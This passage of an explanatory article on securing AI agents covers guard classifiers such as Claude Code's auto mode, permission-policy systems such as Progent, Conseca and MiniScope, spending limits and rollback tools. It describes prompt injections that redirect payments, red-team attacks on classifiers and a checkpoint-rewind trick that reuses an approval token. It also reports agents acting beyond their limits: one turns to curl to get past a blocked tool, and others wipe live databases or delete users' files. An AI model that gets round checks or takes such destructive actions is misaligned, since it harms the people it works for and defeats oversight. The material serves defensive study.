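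The 60% on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong. It leaves out the errors a guard would catch by knowing the right answer, so it isn't a guard's miss rate. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a guard when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. The effect was strongest for models from its own company or family. Checking one proposed payment is easier than answering an exam question, so a guard might do better at it, but the study didn't test that.

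Most models on these leaderboards are now old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar behaviour in a newer test, in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Letting any of the 15 models veto an answer would therefore stop most mistakes, but the weaker models would also veto many correct answers.

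### The guard in Claude Code

The clearest figures for a guard in everyday use come from Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic approval mode that Rehberger attacked. Anthropic introduced it as an option and has since made it the default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software handles an action roughly like this:

1. It applies the user's fixed rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action whatever the guard would decide.
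2. It approves most read-only actions, and most edits to files in the project folder, without asking the guard.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the guard, which Anthropic calls the classifier. If no verdict comes back, the action doesn't run.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and the results because they can contain text written by strangers. This is sensible, since a malicious web page that misleads the agent never reaches the classifier and so can't mislead both. But the classifier also loses useful information. If the agent tries to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell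 whether that name came from a search or the agent made it up.

The agent and the classifier that checks it are less separate in other ways. Both models normally come from Anthropic, and if the usual classifier model is unavailable, the software can use the agent's own model instead. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's, so any task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover and review the work afterwards.

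The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. The model reasons at length about an action and decides again only if the filter flags it. Anthropic tested the original version on real actions by its employees' agents, on dangerous actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to send out private data.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
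|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. In the invoice office, a two-stage guard with the same rates would catch an average of 1.7 of the two wrong payments a month and block about four correct ones. The fast filter alone would block about 85 correct payments.

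The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The main reason for having a guard is to judge what a user meant, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger and misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history.

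The miss rate is much higher when requests are deliberately vague. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the risk or the extent of the permitted damage was not. Of the resulting dangerous actions, 81% went ahead. One reason was incomplete mediation. The software approves edits to project files without running the classifier, and these edits made up more than a third of the 253 actions in the test. Agents often used them when the usual command wasn't available. But even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different tasks. Both sets of figures can be right, because a guard's error rate depends on its workload.

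Later tests were more favourable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands and the testers blocked 143. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, which implies that both approved 110, compared with about 100 if they had failed independently. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

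Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts, as Christodorescu and colleagues recommend. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier.

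### An added layer or a replacement

A company can tell whether its guard model is an added layer by calculating the worst-case damage as if the guard approved everything. If the invoice assistant could still pay only registered suppliers, and no more than €650,000 a month, the guard is an added layer. It may stop the assistant from paying an invoice a second time when a reminder arrives, and when it fails, the loss stays within a limit the company has already accepted.

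Suppose the company then drops the rule about registered accounts, because suppliers sometimes change banks and the guard seems good at recognising forged notices. The office may run more smoothly for months, but the guard has replaced a boundary, so a fraudster who fools it can have the money sent to his own account, which was impossible before.

A guard can also lead a company to take more risks, even if the rules stay the same. If the guard catches 90% of errors and the company then gives the assistant ten times as many invoices, the expected number of wrong payments returns to two a month. The monthly budget would also have to grow, which would increase the worst-case damage.

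Whether a guard improves safety depends on what it replaces. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approval, but arguably a step back for those who checked every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". If a user tells the agent not to publish code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing, but the software can drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

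A deny rule matches a command as written, so a different command with the same effect might get past it. A sandbox or a narrower token limits what any command can reach. With a token that covered only web domains, PocketOS would have kept its database even if a guard had approved the deletion. But somebody has to choose those limits before the work starts, when they may not know what the task will need.

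## Who decides what a task is allowed to do?

Crane knew what his Railway token was for when he created it, so he could have limited it to web domains if Railway had offered that choice. A company that sets up a general-purpose agent usually doesn't know what permissions the agent will need, because users describe the task only later.

### From an app to a sentence

On Android, the operating system's developers define a list of permissions, such as access to the camera or contacts. An app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user accepts or refuses them. This works because the app does a fixed set of things.

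An agent's task can change with each request. In the GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, the user first asks the agent to comment on issue 745 and then to summarize it. The agent needs the comment box only for the first request. No one could have written a policy that fits either request before the user typed it.

One safe way to update the policy is to clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request alone, but then the agent loses everything it learned during the first task. If it keeps its context and a model writes the new policy from it, any comment a stranger left on issue 745 can influence the permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this an open problem and think the solution lies in policy languages precise enough for software to work out how a new rule changes the agent's total privileges.

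### Four possible authors

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes that an authorised administrator, developer or user sets the policy, and that outside text can't expand what it allows. A model could also translate the user's request into a policy. Administrators, developers, users and models each lack some of the knowledge needed to write the policy.

| Author | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
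| Administrator | Knows the organisation's rules | Doesn't know today's task, so has to allow enough for every task |
| Developer | Knows what each tool can do | Doesn't know the company's suppliers, data or staff |
| User | Knows what she wants done | May not understand what a permission allows |
| Model | Can write a detailed policy for every request | May misread the request or believe an attacker's text |

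Developers often don't specify who decides what a task is allowed to do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common toolkits for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has, but don't check by default whether each call is authorised. An invoice assistant built this way can make either any payment or none.

Letting the working agent decide isn't a good alternative. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

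A task's permissions can also come from more than one source. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a maximum set of permissions for each job role, a classifier that considers the task, and a list of permissions that no agent may combine.

### A rule in Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine all four authors. Progent's policies consist of rules about tool calls. For the request to pay the new stationery invoice, one rule could look like this:

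```
allow send_payment
  when { account = "40718826" and amount <= 2000 }
  fallback return "This task may pay only the stationery supplier."
```

A Progent rule starts with "allow" or "forbid" and the name of a tool. Its conditions apply to the arguments of the call and can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text. When Progent blocks a call, the fallback can return a message to the model, ask the user or stop the agent. Ordinary code checks every call, applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

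These conditions cover only one call at a time. The rule can cap a payment at €2,000, but it can't keep a monthly total or detect that the assistant paid the same invoice yesterday, so the company needs other code for those checks.

The organisation, the developer and the user can each add standing rules, in a fixed order of priority, above the policy for the task. A lower layer's rules apply to a call only if no higher layer explicitly allows or forbids it. The company should therefore write its limits as prohibitions. If it wrote a standing rule that allowed payments to every registered supplier, the policy for the stationery invoice couldn't restrict payments to one.

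A model writes the task's policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. After each tool call, Progent can update the policy:

1. A model decides whether the call might require an update, without seeing its result.
2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can decide whether one logical formula follows from another, compares the new policy with the old one.

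Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting that the user chose beforehand. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

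Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. Suppose the first policy lets the invoice assistant pay up to €2,000 to any registered account. After the assistant looks up the stationery supplier, the model narrows the rule to that supplier's account. If an email then announces a change of bank and the model proposes to allow the new account, the solver detects that this would expand the policy, and someone has to approve the change.

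Monotonic confinement keeps permissions from growing unnoticed, but it can't correct a first policy that was too broad. If the first policy allowed payments to any account, a new rule that allowed only the fraudster's account would count as narrowing it and take effect automatically.

### How well Progent's policies work

In Shi and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. The researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. This makes the test harder, but it also removes the protection of monotonic confinement, so the 1.0% mainly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies.

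On AgentDojo, the first policy, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%. Manual review of the policies cut it to 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

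*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's result could lead to an update that relaxes those policies. The solver addresses the second problem only if the approver refuses the bad expansions.

In their independent test of Progent, Narisetty and colleagues used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both to act as the agent and to write the policies. They also wrote an attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, hoping the policy-writing model would allow it. The table shows averages over three runs.

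| Area | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The test is weak evidence because it covered only eight user tasks in each area. Results were close across three runs of the same 24 tasks, so chance had little effect, but other tasks might give different results. The model ignored the attacks in office work even without a defence, so only the other 16 tasks can be used to compare security.

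The low average of 2.6% for the adapted attack may also mean the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. They didn't test attacks with computer-optimised wording or attacks that stayed within the permitted calls. The second kind could be more dangerous, since an email that leads the assistant to pay the wrong registered supplier might not require any expansion. The results have not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, bases its security tools on this kind of defence.

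### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes one policy for each task. Conseca keeps strangers' text away from this model by showing it only the user's request, the tools' documentation and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. Each rule comes with a reason in plain language so that a person can check the rule.

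One sample request is to get unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model's policy prohibits deleting emails. It allows sending one if the sender is the user, the recipient's address is in the company's domain and the subject contains the word "urgent". The policy would therefore block a reply to an email titled "Server down" and allow a reply to one titled "Not urgent".

The reason given for the rule also doesn't match the rule. The reason mentions recipients on the list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any address in the company's domain. As printed, the pattern even accepts an outside domain that begins with the company's. A user who checked only the plain-language reason would miss both problems. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are complex and suggest a simpler language.

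Researchers tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks with files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Over five trials, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca.

They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The fixed policy allowed it in every task. Conseca therefore gave better protection than the fixed policy, and the agent completed almost as many tasks with it, though the test was very small.

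Conseca can't predict steps that depend on untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy's author has to decide what to allow without reading the email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) similarly sets a coding agent's maximum permissions before any text from the project or its tools is available.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services have already defined for OAuth, instead of having a model write the policy. OAuth is a standard that lets an outside app use someone's account without learning the password. Each permission, called a scope, covers a group of operations, such as those for reading mail.

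MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it covers all of the other's operations and more. The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope looks for the least costly set of scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with every planned call covered by at least one chosen scope

Here x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total. Suppose the narrowest scope for each of two calls allows three operations, while a single scope of four operations covers both calls. The total is six with the two narrow scopes and four with the shared one.

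When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, the best commercial models reached 83% optimality and the open models reached at most 34%. MiniScope also identified six real connections between agents and services that had more permissions than they needed.

If the plan needs a new scope, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the session or always, or to refuse it. For example, a user might ask the agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan requires permission to delete messages, so she sees a request for full access to her mailbox. MiniScope holds the real login details itself and blocks any call outside the permissions she has granted.

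The number of operations is a crude measure of harm, since a scope with one operation that deletes everything scores lower than a scope with five read operations. Developers can substitute a different measure, but then somebody has to decide how bad each operation is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set is unique. If two sets tie, developers can't use the score to choose between them, even though the sets may allow different things.

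MiniScope also doesn't restrict what the agent does within a scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not the particular transfer the user's task calls for. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations from the user's request, and reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task in its benchmark and blocked every attack. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that breaking a request into operations can be ambiguous.

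### Does the policy match the request?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the ideal match mutual entailment. Let N be the request in natural language and P the formal policy. For every action a and every situation s that the agent can reach,

N permits a in s if and only if P permits a in s

If P permits something that N doesn't, the agent can do harm. If N permits something that P doesn't, the agent can't finish its work.

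Suppose the user writes, "Pay our usual suppliers' September invoices." The policy might list five accounts and a range of dates. Software can determine exactly which payments this policy permits, but someone has to interpret the request to compare the policy with it. "Usual suppliers" might include a printing company used only twice, and a "September invoice" could be one dated in September or one due that month.

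A second model may misread the sentence just as the first one did, and a user who checks the policy herself may misread the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore concludes that any automated check of mutual entailment is probabilistic. Progent's solver gives exact answers only because it compares two formal policies and does not interpret the request.

The paper suggests research on three ways to narrow the gap:

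- Define the terms in advance. A company could define a usual supplier as one it has paid at least three times in the past year, so that the request and the policy refer to the same list.
- Restrict the language of the request or the policy. A form with fields for the supplier, the month and the maximum amount leaves less to interpret than a free sentence.
- Find a limit on how far a translated policy can differ from the request, and keep the policy up to date as the request changes.

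Even an unreliable translation has an advantage over leaving every decision to the agent, because people can inspect the policy before the agent makes a payment. And if the translator reads only trusted text, as in Conseca, an attacker's email can't change the policy.

### Asking the user

Saltzer and Schroeder explained their principle of psychological acceptability by warning that users make mistakes when they have to translate what they want protected into a very different language. Few users could write Conseca's text patterns, so most products ask for permission in plain words.

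Zhu and colleagues found several approaches to granting permissions in 2025. Claude asked users before every call to a tool they had connected through their own servers. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran low-risk operations automatically and asked about riskier ones, such as network access. Users who connected a service such as Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approved a fixed set of permissions once. People who built their own agents often gave them full access and received no permission prompts.

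People seem to approve far too many requests. When Anthropic compared paid testers with its classifier, the testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, but ordinary users see many more harmless requests, which can make approval a habit.

If the invoice assistant asked an accountant to approve each of its 1,000 payments a month, she would review about 50 per working day, and only two of the 1,000 would be wrong. If she noticed errors as rarely as the testers noticed dangerous commands, she would approve an average of 1.7 of those two.

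Better policies can reduce the number of approval requests. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. Because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show how carefully people would read the prompts. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies like Conseca's to cause less fatigue, but they didn't test this.

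A user who is tired of prompts can also choose "always allow" in MiniScope. She then won't see a prompt when an attacker makes the agent use that permission. Narisetty and colleagues add that in tasks where the agent has to act on a stranger's text, asking the user gives the attacker a chance to deceive her.

Sandboxing, as in Claude Code, reduces permission prompts for work that stays inside the sandbox. It doesn't reduce them for payments, which have to leave the sandbox to reach the bank.

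### When the policy is silent

Progent and Conseca follow the principle of fail-safe defaults by blocking any action that the policy doesn't allow. *MasDrift* (2026) applies the same principle to failures in the check. It uses a model to judge whether some calls are within the authorised scope, and if that model fails, the result is "uncertain", which doesn't count as permission.

Limiting what an agent is allowed to do can stop it from finishing its work. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail prevented the agent from completing any of the 20 tasks. Even Conseca sometimes blocked a harmless step, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, because the task didn't strictly require it. The simple agent then got stuck.

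Progent caused a larger drop in completed tasks in Narisetty and colleagues' test, where the share completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. In office work the share fell by half, although no attack had succeeded there without Progent. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues reported little loss of completed tasks with GPT-4o, so the smaller model in Narisetty and colleagues' test may have written policies that were too strict. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as prevented attacks.

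Refusal by default works well partly because people complain when a system wrongly refuses them. When Progent refuses a tool call, however, it sends a model a message whose standard wording includes "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task."

Giving the model a reason for a refusal helps when it has picked an unsuitable tool and a permitted one would do. But if the checks miss some route, the message encourages the model to look for it. When its approved tool couldn't open a page, Claude Opus 5 used curl instead, which escaped the checks. Conseca also returns a reason for each refusal, but its test agent gave up after repeated failures, up to ten.

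To find mistakes in the policy, a company has to record refusals and have someone read them. If the assistant tries to pay an account that isn't in the register, for example, the refusal could go to the accountant, who can call the supplier on a known number before she changes anything.

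## What limits the harm of a permitted action that is wrong?

Suppose the company's register lists two suppliers called Nordpapier and Nordpaper, and the invoice assistant pays €1,840 to the wrong one. The account is in the register, the amount is under the cap and there is money left in the monthly budget, so the payment passes every check. Access control can't catch this mistake because the policy permits payments to either supplier.

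The company can also ask for more evidence before money moves, and it can arrange its systems so that a wrong action does little harm or someone can reverse it.

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Businesses had this problem long before AI agents existed. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, pointed out that military rules mostly control who can read information, while a business mainly needs its records to be correct. They argued that a lattice of labels isn't enough to keep records correct. Even an authorised user shouldn't be able to change data in a way that loses the company's assets or corrupts its accounts.

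In their model, nobody edits important data directly. Users change it only through well-formed transactions, which are programs that take the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that takes €1,840 out of the cash account must also reduce the company's debt to a supplier by €1,840. Someone certifies each program before the company uses it, and the system then enforces a list of triples:

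(user, program, data that the program may change for this user)

An access matrix might let a clerk write to the ledger, whereas a triple only lets her run one particular program on it. Each program also logs enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

A valid transaction can still record something untrue, since the books balance even if the company pays for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore divide the work between people. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, which can happen only after the other three steps. The records should then match reality unless some of these people conspire.

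The invoice assistant's payment tool could work as a well-formed transaction. The model would supply only the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number, and ordinary code would do the rest:

1. Find an open purchase order, entered by an employee, for this supplier and amount.
2. Check that the warehouse has recorded the delivery.
3. Check that the company hasn't already paid this invoice.
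4. Send the payment, and update the ledger and the log.

A payment to Nordpaper fails at step 1 if only Nordpapier has an open order. A payment with a dropped decimal point also fails at step 1, and a payment for a reminder that looks like a new bill fails at step 3. The tool would still pay the wrong supplier if both suppliers had open orders for €1,840 and had delivered.

The result also depends on who enters the orders and deliveries. If the company lets the assistant do that as well, one misreading can produce false records that agree with each other. Giving each step to a separate copy of the same model would help less than it seems, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

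After an outage in December 2025, Amazon introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, for deciding to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Peer review would be a sensible response to either cause.

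### Limits and delays

Many actions, such as tidying a folder, have no purchase order to compare them with, so a company has to limit the damage in other ways.

A spending limit caps the total loss without judging any single payment, provided the agent can't bypass it or reset the total. A rate limit also gives people time to react. If the assistant can spend at most D euros a day and someone notices wrong payments within t days, the loss before anyone reacts is at most

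D × t

The monthly budget of €650,000 comes to about €31,000 per working day. An accountant who compares the bank statement with the orders every day limits the loss to about €31,000, and one who does so once a week limits it to about €155,000. Both limits assume the accountant recognises a wrong payment when she sees one. A daily limit is also awkward if most invoices fall due at the end of the month.

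Limits have to apply to the effects of commands, not just their number. The PocketOS agent deleted everything with one command, so a limit of ten deletion commands a day would not have helped. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a command's effects instead. In one test, an agent ran a clean-up command in a folder where it was allowed to work. The command would have deleted more than the policy's threshold, so Cordon discarded the deletions before they became permanent.

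Companies can also delay the final step of an action, as Railway does when it keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. The invoice office could hold all payments until the next morning. A delay helps only if someone reviews the waiting actions and the agent can't release them early. It can also cost money, for example if the office pays too late to get a discount.

### Snapshots and backups

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it reverses every later change, including the correct ones, so a company that takes a snapshot every night can lose up to a day's work. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup. The company also has to test that it can restore the data, and somebody has to notice the error before the last good copy expires. For example, if a supplier register has contained a wrong account number for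 six months, every backup of it made in that time contains the same error.

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal web project within ten minutes (retold in Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in Prisma, a toolkit that manages a database's structure. This command can use a shadow database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from a list of past changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables.

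The list of past changes was also out of date, so two tables were missing after the rebuild. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. This account comes from one person's post about a small project, though its explanation of the data loss fits how Prisma treats shadow databases. A filter for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed this command, because "diff" suggests a harmless comparison. A read-only database login would have prevented the loss.

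A larger loss in October 2026 is weaker evidence about agents. The Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit a few weeks before the premiere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edit. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the channel, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

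The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. That phrase could cover an employee who gave an agent too much access. TV4 hasn't published its findings and Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous, so outsiders can't determine the cause from this evidence.

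No one disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can make the edit again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. In another case, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while updating page numbers. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

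### Undoing single actions

Undoing one action at a time avoids losing the good work done since the last snapshot. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEX, an early system for this. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the model's code in advance, so GoEX lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps the result or reverses it.

GoEX undoes actions in different ways depending on where they take place:

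- In a database, it can hold a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees the undo, but slows the system down and can keep other users waiting. Alternatively, a model writes a command that reverses the first one, and GoEX tests the pair on a small imitation of the database.
- For files, it can store earlier versions with Git, a program that programmers use to track changes.
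- For web services such as Slack, it looks for the reverse action in a table. If the table has none, a model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once".

A single wrong undo can do serious harm, as when a command meant to withdraw one message deletes several. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse. For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent to the services mentioned in the user's request. Patil and colleagues didn't report how often the undo worked.

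### Transactions for whole tasks

Cordon delays the permanent effects of a task instead of reversing them afterwards:

1. The agent's changes to files go into a temporary copy. The agent can see them there, but they don't affect the real files.
2. Messages, payments and other actions that affect the outside world wait in an outbox.
3. Ordinary code checks the task's changes and waiting actions together against the policy, including which data each one came from.
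4. If the check succeeds, Cordon makes the changes permanent and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

In the invoice office, this could catch two payments that look fine separately but have the same invoice number. Cordon would still release a payment to the wrong supplier unless a rule or a person identified it as wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped the action in 14 workflows and detected it too late in another five, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. But the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how well Cordon would stop mistakes that nobody anticipated.

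They also ran 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a mistake, the system rolled it back, and the task then had to continue. They compared Cordon with Git commands, which undo changes much as GoEX's file system support does.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median file differences left | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
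| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The simpler Git commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Git's clean command removed these files but didn't restore changed file permissions, which explains the three failures in the last row.

The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds, about 23% longer, when someone approved every risky action, and 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected them, because rejected tasks ended early. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary work, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

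An undo can also make an agent more effective when software can detect that something went wrong. STRATUS, a 2025 system, uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. It keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep or reverse them, according to *POLAR* (2026). *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. A payment to the wrong supplier produces no such measure of severity, so the company may not find out until the right supplier complains.

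### Effects that have left the system

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can itself cause harm. Many agent toolkits save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes when a service Bob controls returns a faulty reply. The toolkit restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent pays Bob again.

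Banks use a unique reference for each payment to stop ordinary programs from paying twice. If a program retries a payment, it sends the same reference, and the bank recognises the duplicate. A restored model writes its request again and may generate a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. In a simulation with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, all ten restores led to duplicate actions, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

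A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. In another example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. A dishonest employee lets the agent delete the data, rewinds the agent to just after the approval, and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used tokens.

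Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record, outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a model would compare each new request with this record. It would return the old result for a repeated action and block a different one until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built this yet, and the comparing model could make mistakes. A simpler option for the invoice office is to have its payment tool compute the bank reference from the supplier and invoice number. A repeated payment would then get the same reference, as long as the model reads both correctly again.

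Once an action affects someone outside the system, the company can often only compensate for it:

| Wrong action | Possible remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a ledger entry | Restore the old entry | A good copy |
| Paying the wrong supplier | Ask for a refund | The supplier's cooperation |
| Emailing the wrong delivery date | Send a correction | The reader seeing it in time |
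| Revealing a password | Change the password | Nobody having used it yet |
| Revealing a list of salaries | None that restores secrecy | |

In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed organising such remedies with a method called the saga, which divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts this method to agents and records which steps depend on each other, so that the system can determine what to compensate for. POLAR calculates how reversible an action is and shows the user the recovery steps before she approves it. This could also warn her when an action has no good remedy.

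Few agent systems can undo a wrong action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent recovery systems, including Cordon and ACRFence, and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

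### Finding out what happened

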